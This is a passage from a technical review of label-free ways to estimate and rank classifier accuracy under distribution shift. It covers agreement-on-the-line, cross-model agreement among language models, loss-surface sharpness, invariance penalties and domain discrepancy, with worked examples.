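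| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 |

When accuracy follows a line closely, agreement follows nearly the same line; otherwise, agreement doesn't follow a line closely either. For an ImageNet model with a source accuracy of 76%, the agreement line predicts a target accuracy of 66.0% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 64.0% from the accuracy line, which requires labels to fit.

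Baek and colleagues have no proof that the accuracy and agreement lines must coincide, and they found the match only for neural networks. The accuracies of random forests, nearest-neighbor methods and other classical models fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreement fell on a different line. Models that rely on the same shortcut could also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would overstate their accuracy.

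### One line, one order

The procedure above, which Baek and colleagues call ALine-S, applies the same function to every model's source accuracy. If the slope is positive, the function is increasing, so the estimates rank the models in the same order as source accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, for example, source accuracies of 76% and 80% become estimates of 66.0% and 70.7%. ALine-S therefore has the same rank correlation and selection regret as source accuracy on every target and for every pool.

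ALine-S adds an estimate of the accuracy level, which helps someone decide whether any candidate is good enough to use. It also provides a warning that source accuracy may be an unreliable guide, because accuracy probably doesn't follow a line if agreement doesn't. Baek and colleagues recommend checking whether agreement follows a line before choosing a model by source accuracy. The hospital with 45 tumor classifiers would find that agreement is scattered and learn not to trust its default ranking, but the check doesn't provide a better one.

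### What individual pairs add

A variant called ALine-D also uses how each model agrees with the others. If the agreement line applies to accuracy, then for every pair of models i and j,

½(tᵢ + tⱼ) = Tᵢⱼ + a · [½(sᵢ + sⱼ) − Sᵢⱼ].

Here sᵢ and tᵢ are the probits of model i's source and target accuracy, and Sᵢⱼ and Tᵢⱼ are the probits of the source and target agreement between models i and j. Only the target accuracies are unknown, so n models give n(n − 1)/2 such equations in n unknowns, which ALine-D solves by least squares. The solution is unique if there are at least three models.

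Solving these equations by hand shows where the new order comes from. Let rᵢ be the average vertical distance of model i's pairs from the fitted agreement line, counted as positive above the line. If the line was fitted by least squares to all pairs, the ALine-D estimate is

tᵢ = a · sᵢ + b + 2 · (n − 1)/(n − 2) · rᵢ.

The first two terms are the ALine-S estimate. The last term raises the estimate for a model that agrees with the rest of the pool on the target data more than expected from its source agreement. In a large pool, this correction is about twice the average distance.

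Suppose the hospital's agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, and classifiers A and B have source accuracies of 95% and 94%. ALine-S then estimates 90.6% for A and 89.3% for B. If A's pairs lie on average 0.05 below the line and B's lie on average 0.05 above it, ALine-D estimates 88.8% for A and 91.1% for B, so it ranks B first instead of A.

This correction helps if the models that keep agreeing with the pool are more accurate, but it does harm if most of the pool fails in the same way. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 45 classifiers label every patch normal on slides where half the patches contain tumor, and the other 15 are right on 95% of patches and make their mistakes independently. On average, a failing classifier would agree with each other classifier in the pool on about 83% of patches, and an accurate one on about 63%. If all 45 had similar accuracy and agreement on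 the source data, ALine-D would rank the failing classifiers first.

### Measurements of ranking

Baek and colleagues mainly report estimation error. On Camelyon17, ALine-D was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 8.3 for ALine-S, 11.9 for ATC and 13.3 for average confidence. They also report a rank correlation of 0.995, but it is for ranking corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 by a single network's accuracy, so it doesn't measure how well ALine-D ranks models.

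In *ODP-Bench*, the broadest test of ranking, Yu and colleagues compare ten methods, including one they call Agreement, on 29 targets. Agreement had a Spearman coefficient above 0.7 on 20 targets, more than any other method did. Its average over all 29 was 0.67, just behind ATC's 0.68. The coefficient was 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different experimental batches. But it was −0.637 on Camelyon17 and −0.530 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays where the target is the subgroup on which models do worst.

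Yu and colleagues describe the method as using agreement-on-the-line to predict performance, which could mean either ALine-S or ALine-D. If they used ALine-S and the fitted slopes were positive, these coefficients are the same as those for source accuracy. If they used ALine-D, the results show how well it ranks models, but not whether it improves on source accuracy, which the comparison does not include. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on PACS, source accuracy and an agreement method nearly tied, as one would expect if the agreement method largely reproduces the source-accuracy order.

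The negative coefficient on Camelyon17 is a problem for a hospital in either case. Baek and colleagues found low estimation error on that dataset, but they used a different pool of models, and low estimation error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Many current classifiers are foundation models that developers have adapted with a little extra training, known as fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point may make nearly the same mistakes, and then they agree too often for the agreement line to match the accuracy line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making such models differ:

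- starting the final layer, or head, from different random weights
- showing the training examples in a different order
- training each model on a different random 10% of the data.

Only random heads reliably made the two lines match. In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on top of a frozen vision-language model, CLIP. ALine-D's estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random heads, 37.0% with different orders of the training data, and 35.9% with different subsets of it. Fully fine-tuned language models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker. For networks trained from scratch, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues got the closest match from different training data.

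When only the order or the subset differed, agreement still followed a line, but the line was close to the diagonal. The models agreed about as often on the target data as on the source data, so the method predicted almost no loss of accuracy. A high R² does not rule out this error. The error does not affect ranking with ALine-S, because a line near the diagonal also preserves the source-accuracy order.

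The pool can also combine different foundation models. Language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, fine-tuned on the same question-answering task, fell on one accuracy line and a matching agreement line. Image models with different pretraining can follow different accuracy lines. The method also failed for checkpoints of the language model OLMo without fine-tuning, and their source and target performance were only weakly related.

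The threshold for treating a low agreement R² as a warning that ALine-D may be inaccurate needs to be strict. On a blurred version of CIFAR-100, agreement had an R² of 0.93, yet ALine-D's estimates were off by 66% of the true accuracy, compared with 25% for ATC's. ATC was more accurate than ALine-D on 11 of the 12 targets where R² was below 0.95.

The paper's closest test of ranking uses a pool of language models pretrained on different texts. ALine-D's estimates correlated with target performance at 0.98 both on questions about Amazon reviews and on questions about Reddit posts. An older score, ProjNorm, reached 0.64 and 0.79. This comparison, too, leaves out source performance, which would probably do about as well as ALine-D because its relationship with target performance is nearly linear on both targets.

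### Checking one answer with a second language model

Most research on agreement among language models asks whether a particular answer is right, without measuring a shift between source and target data. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer. They measure how unlikely the verifier finds it with cross-model perplexity,

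CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pᵥ(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where y₁, …, y_T are the pieces of text, or tokens, in the answer and pᵥ is the probability that the verifier gives to each. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives that year a low probability, so the CMP is high and flags the answer as a likely error.

They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, CMP averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A simpler check has the verifier answer the question itself and tests whether the two answers match. Among pairs of models with clearly different accuracy, this check did about as well as CMP on MMLU (0.76 against 0.75) and much better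 on school math problems (0.90 against 0.62), but it takes more computation.

Averaging CMP over many questions would give one score per model, but Gorbett and Jana don't test whether it ranks models correctly. In every pair they tested, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. When two models were within one point of each other on a set of trivia questions, the AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance. Models on a shortlist are often closely matched. The study's models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

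### Shared errors

Agreement alone could rank models if their mistakes were independent. With two classes, let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the accuracies of three models that all do better than chance, and let g₁₂ be the share of inputs on which models 1 and 2 agree. Independence implies

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2A₁ − 1)(2A₂ − 1),

and likewise for the other two pairs. Three measured agreement rates then determine the three accuracies. If the rates are 74% for models 1 and 2, 66% for 1 and 3, and 62% for 2 and 3, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

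Now suppose that models 2 and 3 share many of their mistakes, so they agree on 80% of the inputs instead of 62%, while all the accuracies and the other agreement rates stay the same. The same equations then give estimated accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82%. The best model drops to last place because the extra agreement between the two weaker models raises their estimates and lowers its own.

Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It finds higher rates for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for more accurate models, which suggests that the rate rises as models improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this rate from how often both models fail on the same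 question. The distinction matters because two models that fail on the same question still disagree if their wrong answers differ.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Ranking these models by agreement with the majority would penalize the best one wherever it was right and the majority was wrong.

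Adding models helps little when their errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models estimating unknown quantities. Averaging n estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

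Choosing models from different families seems a natural remedy, but it may not achieve much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge whether claims were true. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

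If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent, 4.2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 3.3% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, when they used one kind of classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

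A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, consistency reached 0.8 in 77% of cases, and the consistent answer was wrong in 48% of those.

### Ranking by consensus

Agreement with a consensus can still rank models well when the consensus is nearly always right and the candidates differ widely. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on eye charts. Agreement with the majority label correlated with accuracy at 0.998, and accuracy ranged from about 43% to 97%. Each model's own answers counted toward the majority, which raises the correlation slightly.

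When model judges score open-ended answers, their agreement can instead be lower for better models. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.513 between quality scores and judge agreement across 32 language models. Ranking these models by judge agreement would therefore tend to favor the lower-scoring ones.

The weighted ranking in *CoEval* relies less on judges that disagree with the rest of the panel. Adding a judge that scored at random lowered the plain average's Spearman coefficient from 0.88 to 0.85, but the weighted ranking's stayed at 0.95 because the new judge received a weight of zero. A random judge is easy to detect because it agrees with no other judge, but judges that share a bias agree with one another, so the same weighting could give them more influence.

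## Training sweeps that test loss-surface flatness

Unlike confidence and agreement, sharpness uses no target data. To test it, researchers train many models with different settings (a training sweep) and compare each model's sharpness with its error on shifted data.

### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Let L(w) be the training loss of a network with weights w, and let η be a small change to the weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measure sharpness in two ways:

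average-case sharpness = E[L(w + η)] − L(w), where η is random noise with standard deviation ρ in each weight

worst-case sharpness = max L(w + η) − L(w), over all changes η of size at most ρ.

At a minimum of the loss, both measures depend on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For small ρ, average-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and worst-case sharpness, with perturbations measured by Euclidean length, is about ρ²/2 times the largest.

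These definitions can give different values to networks that compute the same function. For example, a two-layer network with one hidden ReLU unit computes f(x) = v · max(0, ux). Its only training example is x = 1 with the correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error. The weights u = v = 1 fit this example perfectly, and so do u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input because the factors of 10 cancel. But if v rises by 0.01, the output at x = 1 becomes 1.01 for the first network and 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 for the second. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 in both weights, average-case sharpness is about 0.0002 for the first network and 0.01 for the second.

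Adaptive sharpness corrects this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising v by 1% now multiplies the output by 1.01 in both networks, and both have an adaptive sharpness of about 0.0002.

Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by a constant above one lowers the loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness with logit normalization, which divides each input's logits by their standard deviation across classes.

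### Why flatness might help under shift

The usual argument for flatness is that a shift moves the loss surface slightly while the weights stay where they are. Suppose the minimum moves by 0.1 along one direction. The loss then rises by 0.005 if the second derivative there is 1, and by 0.5 if it is 100. The argument favors the flatter model only if the minimum moves about equally far for both models, which can't be determined from the training data.

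Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, turn the intuition into a bound. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M · √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n].

Here M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and d measures how differently the source and target examples are spread over the cells. The term ε is the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in the same cell. A second theorem bounds ε by a multiple of sharpness plus a remainder, so a flatter model has a smaller upper bound on its target loss.

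The second theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The theorem also assumes that the loss varies smoothly within each cell, and that the training example with the highest loss in a cell lies close to a point where the loss is at its lowest. The bound can be very loose. In a synthetic experiment by Zou and colleagues with 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, the last term is about 5M, or five times the largest possible loss.

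Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive another bound, which adds sharpness to the distance between the source and target distributions. They assume that the loss changes gradually with the inputs and labels, which for a single model already limits the difference between source and target loss to a multiple of that distance. The sharpness term therefore only makes the bound looser.

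Zou and colleagues also tested small networks on rotated handwritten digits, holding out one angle at a time. They used four training methods with six random seeds each, and flatter networks tended to be more accurate at the unseen angle. But before combining the methods in one plot, they rescaled the sharpness values to make the methods comparable. Someone ranking models trained with different methods would have to know the right rescaling.

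### Image and language models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on much larger models. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, which should make ranking easier than in a mixed pool. Their pools included:

- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with different data augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their source errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
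- Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.
- 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The table shows Kendall's coefficient between sharpness and error for the image models, at the smallest radius tested. A positive value means that flatter models tended to be more accurate. A coefficient of 0.46, for example, means that the flatter model had the lower error in 73% of pairs.

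| Pool | Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet (source) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Worst-case, normalized | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| From scratch | Worst-case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| From scratch | Average-case, normalized | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| From scratch | Average-case | −0.55 | −0.40 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet-21k | Worst-case, normalized | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.53 | −0.46 |
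| ImageNet-21k | Worst-case | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| ImageNet-21k | Average-case, normalized | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet-21k | Average-case | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| CLIP | Worst-case, normalized | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| CLIP | Worst-case | 0.19 | −0.37 | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| CLIP | Average-case, normalized | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| CLIP | Average-case | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.67 | −0.60 |

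Normalized average-case sharpness, in the pool of models trained from scratch, is the only measure that supports preferring flat models on all three shifted targets. Without normalization, it favors sharp models in that pool, and even with normalization it has negative coefficients in the other two pools. A user without target labels wouldn't know which version to trust. The tables also don't include source accuracy as a predictor, so they can't show whether the one successful measure improves on it.

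The CLIP models are the clearest case in which sharper models did better under shift. In about five of every six pairs of models, the one with higher unnormalized average-case sharpness had lower error on ImageNet-A. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. Higher rates generally produced flatter models but also changed CLIP's original features more. Those features were robust because they came from a much larger dataset. When networks are trained from scratch, however, high learning rates can improve accuracy. Sharpness therefore partly reflects a training setting whose effect on accuracy can differ between fine-tuning and training from scratch.

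A proxy would be useful for the BERT models, because their source accuracies were almost equal while their accuracy on one set of shifted sentences ranged from 5% to 55%. Worst-case sharpness had coefficients between −0.24 and −0.07 on the three shifted sets. Average-case sharpness had coefficients ranging from −0.58 on one set to 0.24 on another.

### Subgroups and whole pools

To check whether transformers or large datasets were responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They kept only models with at most 1% training error and tried 12 definitions of sharpness at several radii.

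Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup, which blends pairs of training images, flatter networks were clearly more accurate on source data. Across all ResNets, the coefficient for adaptive worst-case sharpness was only 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without it.

Flatter networks can have lower error within each training group but higher error when the groups are combined. Suppose two networks trained with augmentation have errors of 5% and 6% and sharpness values of 3 and 4, while two trained without it have errors of 8% and 9% and sharpness values of 1 and 2. The flatter network is better within each group, but Kendall's coefficient between sharpness and error over all four is −0.33. Choosing the flattest network gives an error of 8%, while the best network has an error of 5%.

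On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the highest coefficient across all definitions and radii was 0.24 for the ResNets and 0.08 for the transformers. Correcting for rescaling didn't reliably help. For the ResNets, ordinary sharpness often did better than adaptive sharpness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that one definition of sharpness can work everywhere. In a simple linear model with coefficients β, suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sharpness of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with 1 against 0.5. The average-case measure suits data in which few features matter, and the worst-case measure suits data in which many do.

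They conclude that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling are poor general indicators of accuracy. An earlier sweep of 12,000 models on the DomainBed benchmarks also showed little correlation between sharpness and target accuracy. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on PACS, sharpness ranked the models far worse than source accuracy did.

### Training methods that seek flatness

Training for flatness can raise target accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to minimize the worst-case loss within a radius ρ of the weights. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. SWAD averages the weights from many points in training, and Zou and colleagues cite it as evidence that flatter minima improve accuracy on new domains.

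Schapiro and Zhao compared SAM with Adam, a standard training algorithm, on four shifted datasets:

| Dataset | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| Digits with shifted pixel values | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Forest types farther from water | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| School portraits from later years | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The average gain was 3.4 percentage points, and about two-thirds of it came from the digits with shifted pixel values. Choosing the best of eight SAM variants on each dataset raises the average gain to 5.4 points, but identifying the best variant requires target labels. SAM also used a learning rate ten times as high as Adam's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

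Such a gain doesn't imply that sharpness can rank finished models. The experiment compares models trained with and without SAM on the same task, whereas a ranking covers models that also differ in augmentation, learning rate and other settings. In the four-network example, SAM might make every network flatter and more accurate but still leave the two unaugmented ones flattest. SAM may also improve accuracy for reasons other than flatness. Schapiro and Zhao cite earlier work showing that low sharpness doesn't explain all of SAM's benefits.

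### When regularization makes models sharper

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that SAM can even make models sharper. They trained networks under six conditions with ten seeds each. For a given seed, every condition started from the same weights and used the same order of training data. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness is the Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how the loss responds to scaling all the weights together and is unaffected by the layer rescaling described above. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on source data.

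| Condition | Source accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.186 | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.096 | 0.127 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 0.077 | 3.940 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 0.014 | 5.571 |

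Choosing the flattest condition would lower accuracy on corrupted images by 12.8 points. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that regularized networks learn more complex functions with tighter boundaries between classes, which makes their minima sharper.

Preferring sharp models instead would add nothing to source accuracy here, because both rank the six conditions in the same order. On CIFAR-100, ranking the conditions by source accuracy exactly matches their ranking by accuracy on corrupted images, while ranking them by sharpness gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.71. On TinyImageNet, sharpness does better, with a coefficient of 0.66 against 0.49 for source accuracy, but several of the conditions differ by less than the uncertainty in their averages.

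Sharper models weren't always better either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's radius on CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.25 gave 68.5% accuracy on corrupted images, while 0.5 gave a still sharper model with 52.8% accuracy, below the baseline. The smallest radius made the model flatter than the baseline and slightly more accurate. They warn against comparing sharpness across architectures or training settings, but choosing from a varied pool of models would require that comparison. They tested distribution shift only with synthetic corruptions.

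### Newer flatness measures

Two newer measures correlate better with the generalization gap, the difference between training and test loss, but both sets of tests used only source data. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the soft rank of the Hessian,

Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and λ is the strength of weight decay. Each eigenvalue adds at most one, so a single very large eigenvalue can't dominate the score. Across small networks trained on three image datasets, Kendall's coefficient with the gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the sum of the eigenvalues and 0.08 for the largest one. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a model can do equally badly on training and test data. Anyone with held-out source labels can also measure the gap directly.

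Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact flatness formula for the final layer of convolutional networks. The measure's Spearman correlation with the generalization gap was 0.76 across 84 ResNet-18 networks, 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16. The experiment they describe as a test under distribution shift adds wrong labels to the training data and doesn't use a new target distribution.

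Their augmentation experiment resembles the example of the four networks. Flatter networks had smaller gaps within each of four augmentation settings, with Spearman coefficients from 0.58 to 0.73. But the networks trained without augmentation were, on average, both the flattest and the least accurate. Their accuracy averaged 73.5%, compared with 80.6% to 82.2% for the three augmented groups.

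## Training sweeps that test invariance penalties and domain discrepancy

Invariance penalties measure how differently a model behaves across its training domains, such as hospitals, cameras or artists, because large differences may show that it relies on an unstable pattern. Unlike sharpness, they use information about which domain each training example came from. Domain discrepancy compares the source inputs with the unlabeled target inputs, usually through the features each model computes from them.

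### Two penalties for unstable behavior

Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this example to argue that a model should ignore the background, because its link to the label varies between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. This is hard to compute, so they propose a simpler penalty. Let f be the model's logits, Rₑ its average loss in training domain e, and w a number that multiplies all the logits. Then

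IRM penalty = Σₑ [d/dw Rₑ(w · f) at w = 1]².

The penalty is zero if no small change in the scale of the logits would lower the loss in any domain.

A simple case shows what it measures. Suppose a two-class model has the same confidence c on every input, with a difference of a between its two logits. With the usual training loss, the derivative for domain e is

a · (c − accuracy in domain e).

The penalty therefore measures miscalibration in each domain, multiplied by the size of the logits. A model with 85% confidence and patch accuracies of 90% and 80% at two hospitals has a penalty of 0.015. If its accuracy were 85% at both hospitals, the penalty would be zero.

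Another penalty is the variance of the risks, where a risk is the average loss in one domain. For m training domains with mean risk R̄, it is

(1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)².

Risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 across three domains have a variance of 0.0067. The variance penalty also rises when one domain is harder than the others. If one hospital's slides are blurry, even a model that uses only tumor tissue will have a higher risk there.

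### The model with all-zero logits

A model whose logits are all zero gives every class the same probability. Multiplying its logits by w changes nothing, so its IRM penalty is zero. Its risk is log k in every domain, where k is the number of classes, so the variance of its risks is also zero. Neither penalty can be negative, so ranking by either one alone can put this useless model first. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor that uses no features is invariant but has little predictive power.

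Training with the IRM penalty can produce such a model. In three two-class tasks in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one version of IRM ended with a loss of 0.69 on both source and target data, which is log 2, the loss of a model with all-zero logits. Ordinary training gave higher target losses, from 0.73 to 1.44, because confident mistakes add more loss than undecided predictions.

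The penalty can still add useful information to source accuracy. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color is a shortcut. The digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain. The color does so 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the target. The table compares three models, with the penalty calculated for squared error:

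| Model | Source accuracy | IRM penalty | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, follows color | 85% | 0.0036 | 10% |
| Uses only shape | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| All-zero output | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Source accuracy ranks the color model first. The penalty ranks it last but can't separate the other two. Subtracting r times the penalty from source accuracy puts the top two in the correct order if r is above about 28. A smaller r leaves the color model first, and the source data don't show which r to use.

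Finite samples make the tie worse. To imitate sampling noise, Kamath and colleagues changed the rates in a similar example with three training domains by at most half a percentage point. The model that uses only shape then no longer had a penalty of exactly zero, but the all-zero model did. Minimizing the loss under a strict zero-penalty condition selected the all-zero model.

### Logit scale

Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant doesn't change any predicted class, but it changes the IRM penalty. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of the inputs in each of two training domains:

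| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.30 |

With doubled logits, this equally accurate model has a penalty 20 times as high as the earlier model with accuracies of 90% and 80%, so ranking by the penalty would put the less stable model first. Temperature scaling on the pooled source data would bring the overconfident model's penalty back to zero, but it wouldn't change the all-zero model's penalty, because that model's logits stay at zero at any temperature.

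Arjovsky and colleagues dealt with a related problem when they designed the penalty. In an earlier version, shrinking the features and enlarging the final classifier by the same factor could push the penalty toward zero without changing the predictions. They prevented this by fixing the final classifier at w = 1, but the penalty still depends on the scale of the logits.

Large logits can also hide instability when the penalty is computed on the training examples. If a model classifies all of them correctly with a logit difference of 10, the derivative in each domain is only about −0.0005, whether the model uses shape or color. It is therefore better to compute the penalty on held-out source data.

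### Why a small penalty may not persist

A penalty of zero on the training domains doesn't determine how a model behaves elsewhere. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, and color does so 80% and 75% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the target. Four models that treat the two classes symmetrically have zero penalty:

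| Model | Average source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| More confident when color agrees with shape | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Uses only shape | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| More confident when color contradicts shape | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| All-zero output | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Choosing the zero-penalty model with the lowest source loss gives a target loss of 0.38. Ordinary training gives a lower target loss, 0.28, although its penalty is slightly above zero. More training domains wouldn't help if color remained about as reliable in them. The example shows a difference in loss but not in accuracy, because every model here except the all-zero one predicts the class that the shape indicates and is 90% accurate on the target.

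Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that accuracy can suffer too. They assume that some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, and that dₑ other features relate to it in ways that vary. With at most dₑ training domains, and under mild conditions, some linear model uses the varying features, satisfies the IRM condition exactly, and is more accurate on the source data than the best model that ignores those features. For example, with three training hospitals and ten varying features, neither the IRM condition nor source accuracy would rule this model out.

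In each training domain, the varying features cluster around a center. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near these centers and all the features everywhere else. With many varying features, nearly all source examples lie near a center, so the invariance penalty is tiny. With 1,000 varying features and one choice of radius around the centers, at most about 3 in 100 trillion source examples fall outside these regions. But a target domain with a distant center lies almost entirely outside them, and there the predictor behaves like a model from ordinary training. If the varying features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough in the target domain, the predictor is wrong on nearly every input there. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to the variance of risks.

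The construction proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training usually finds one. Still, the hospital can't rule out such a predictor by measuring the penalty at other hospitals.

### Measuring domain discrepancy

Unlabeled target inputs at least show whether the target lies in unfamiliar territory. One measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let s and s′ be features of source inputs, t and t′ features of target inputs, and k a similarity function such as k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²). Then

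MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(s, t).

The discrepancy is near zero if inputs from different domains are as similar as inputs from the same domain. If every source feature is 0, every target feature is 1 and γ = 1, the similarity is 1 within each domain and about 0.37 between them, so the discrepancy is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. A simpler version adds the squared distance between the domains' mean feature vectors to the squared distance between their covariance matrices. The Fréchet distance between datasets also compares means and covariances.

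The H-divergence uses a classifier instead:

1. Compute a model's features for equal numbers of source and target inputs.
2. Train a second classifier, from a chosen class H, to tell which dataset each feature vector came from.
3. Measure its accuracy A on held-out inputs and calculate 2A − 1.

The result is 0 if the domain classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right. Definitions differ in scale, which doesn't affect a ranking.

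### The Ben-David bound

A classical argument by Ben-David and colleagues connects discrepancy to target error. Let h be a classifier in H and r any other rule in H. Let D be the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on target data and on source data. The disagreement discrepancy of Rosenfeld and Garg is a version of D for one fixed classifier. The argument has three steps:

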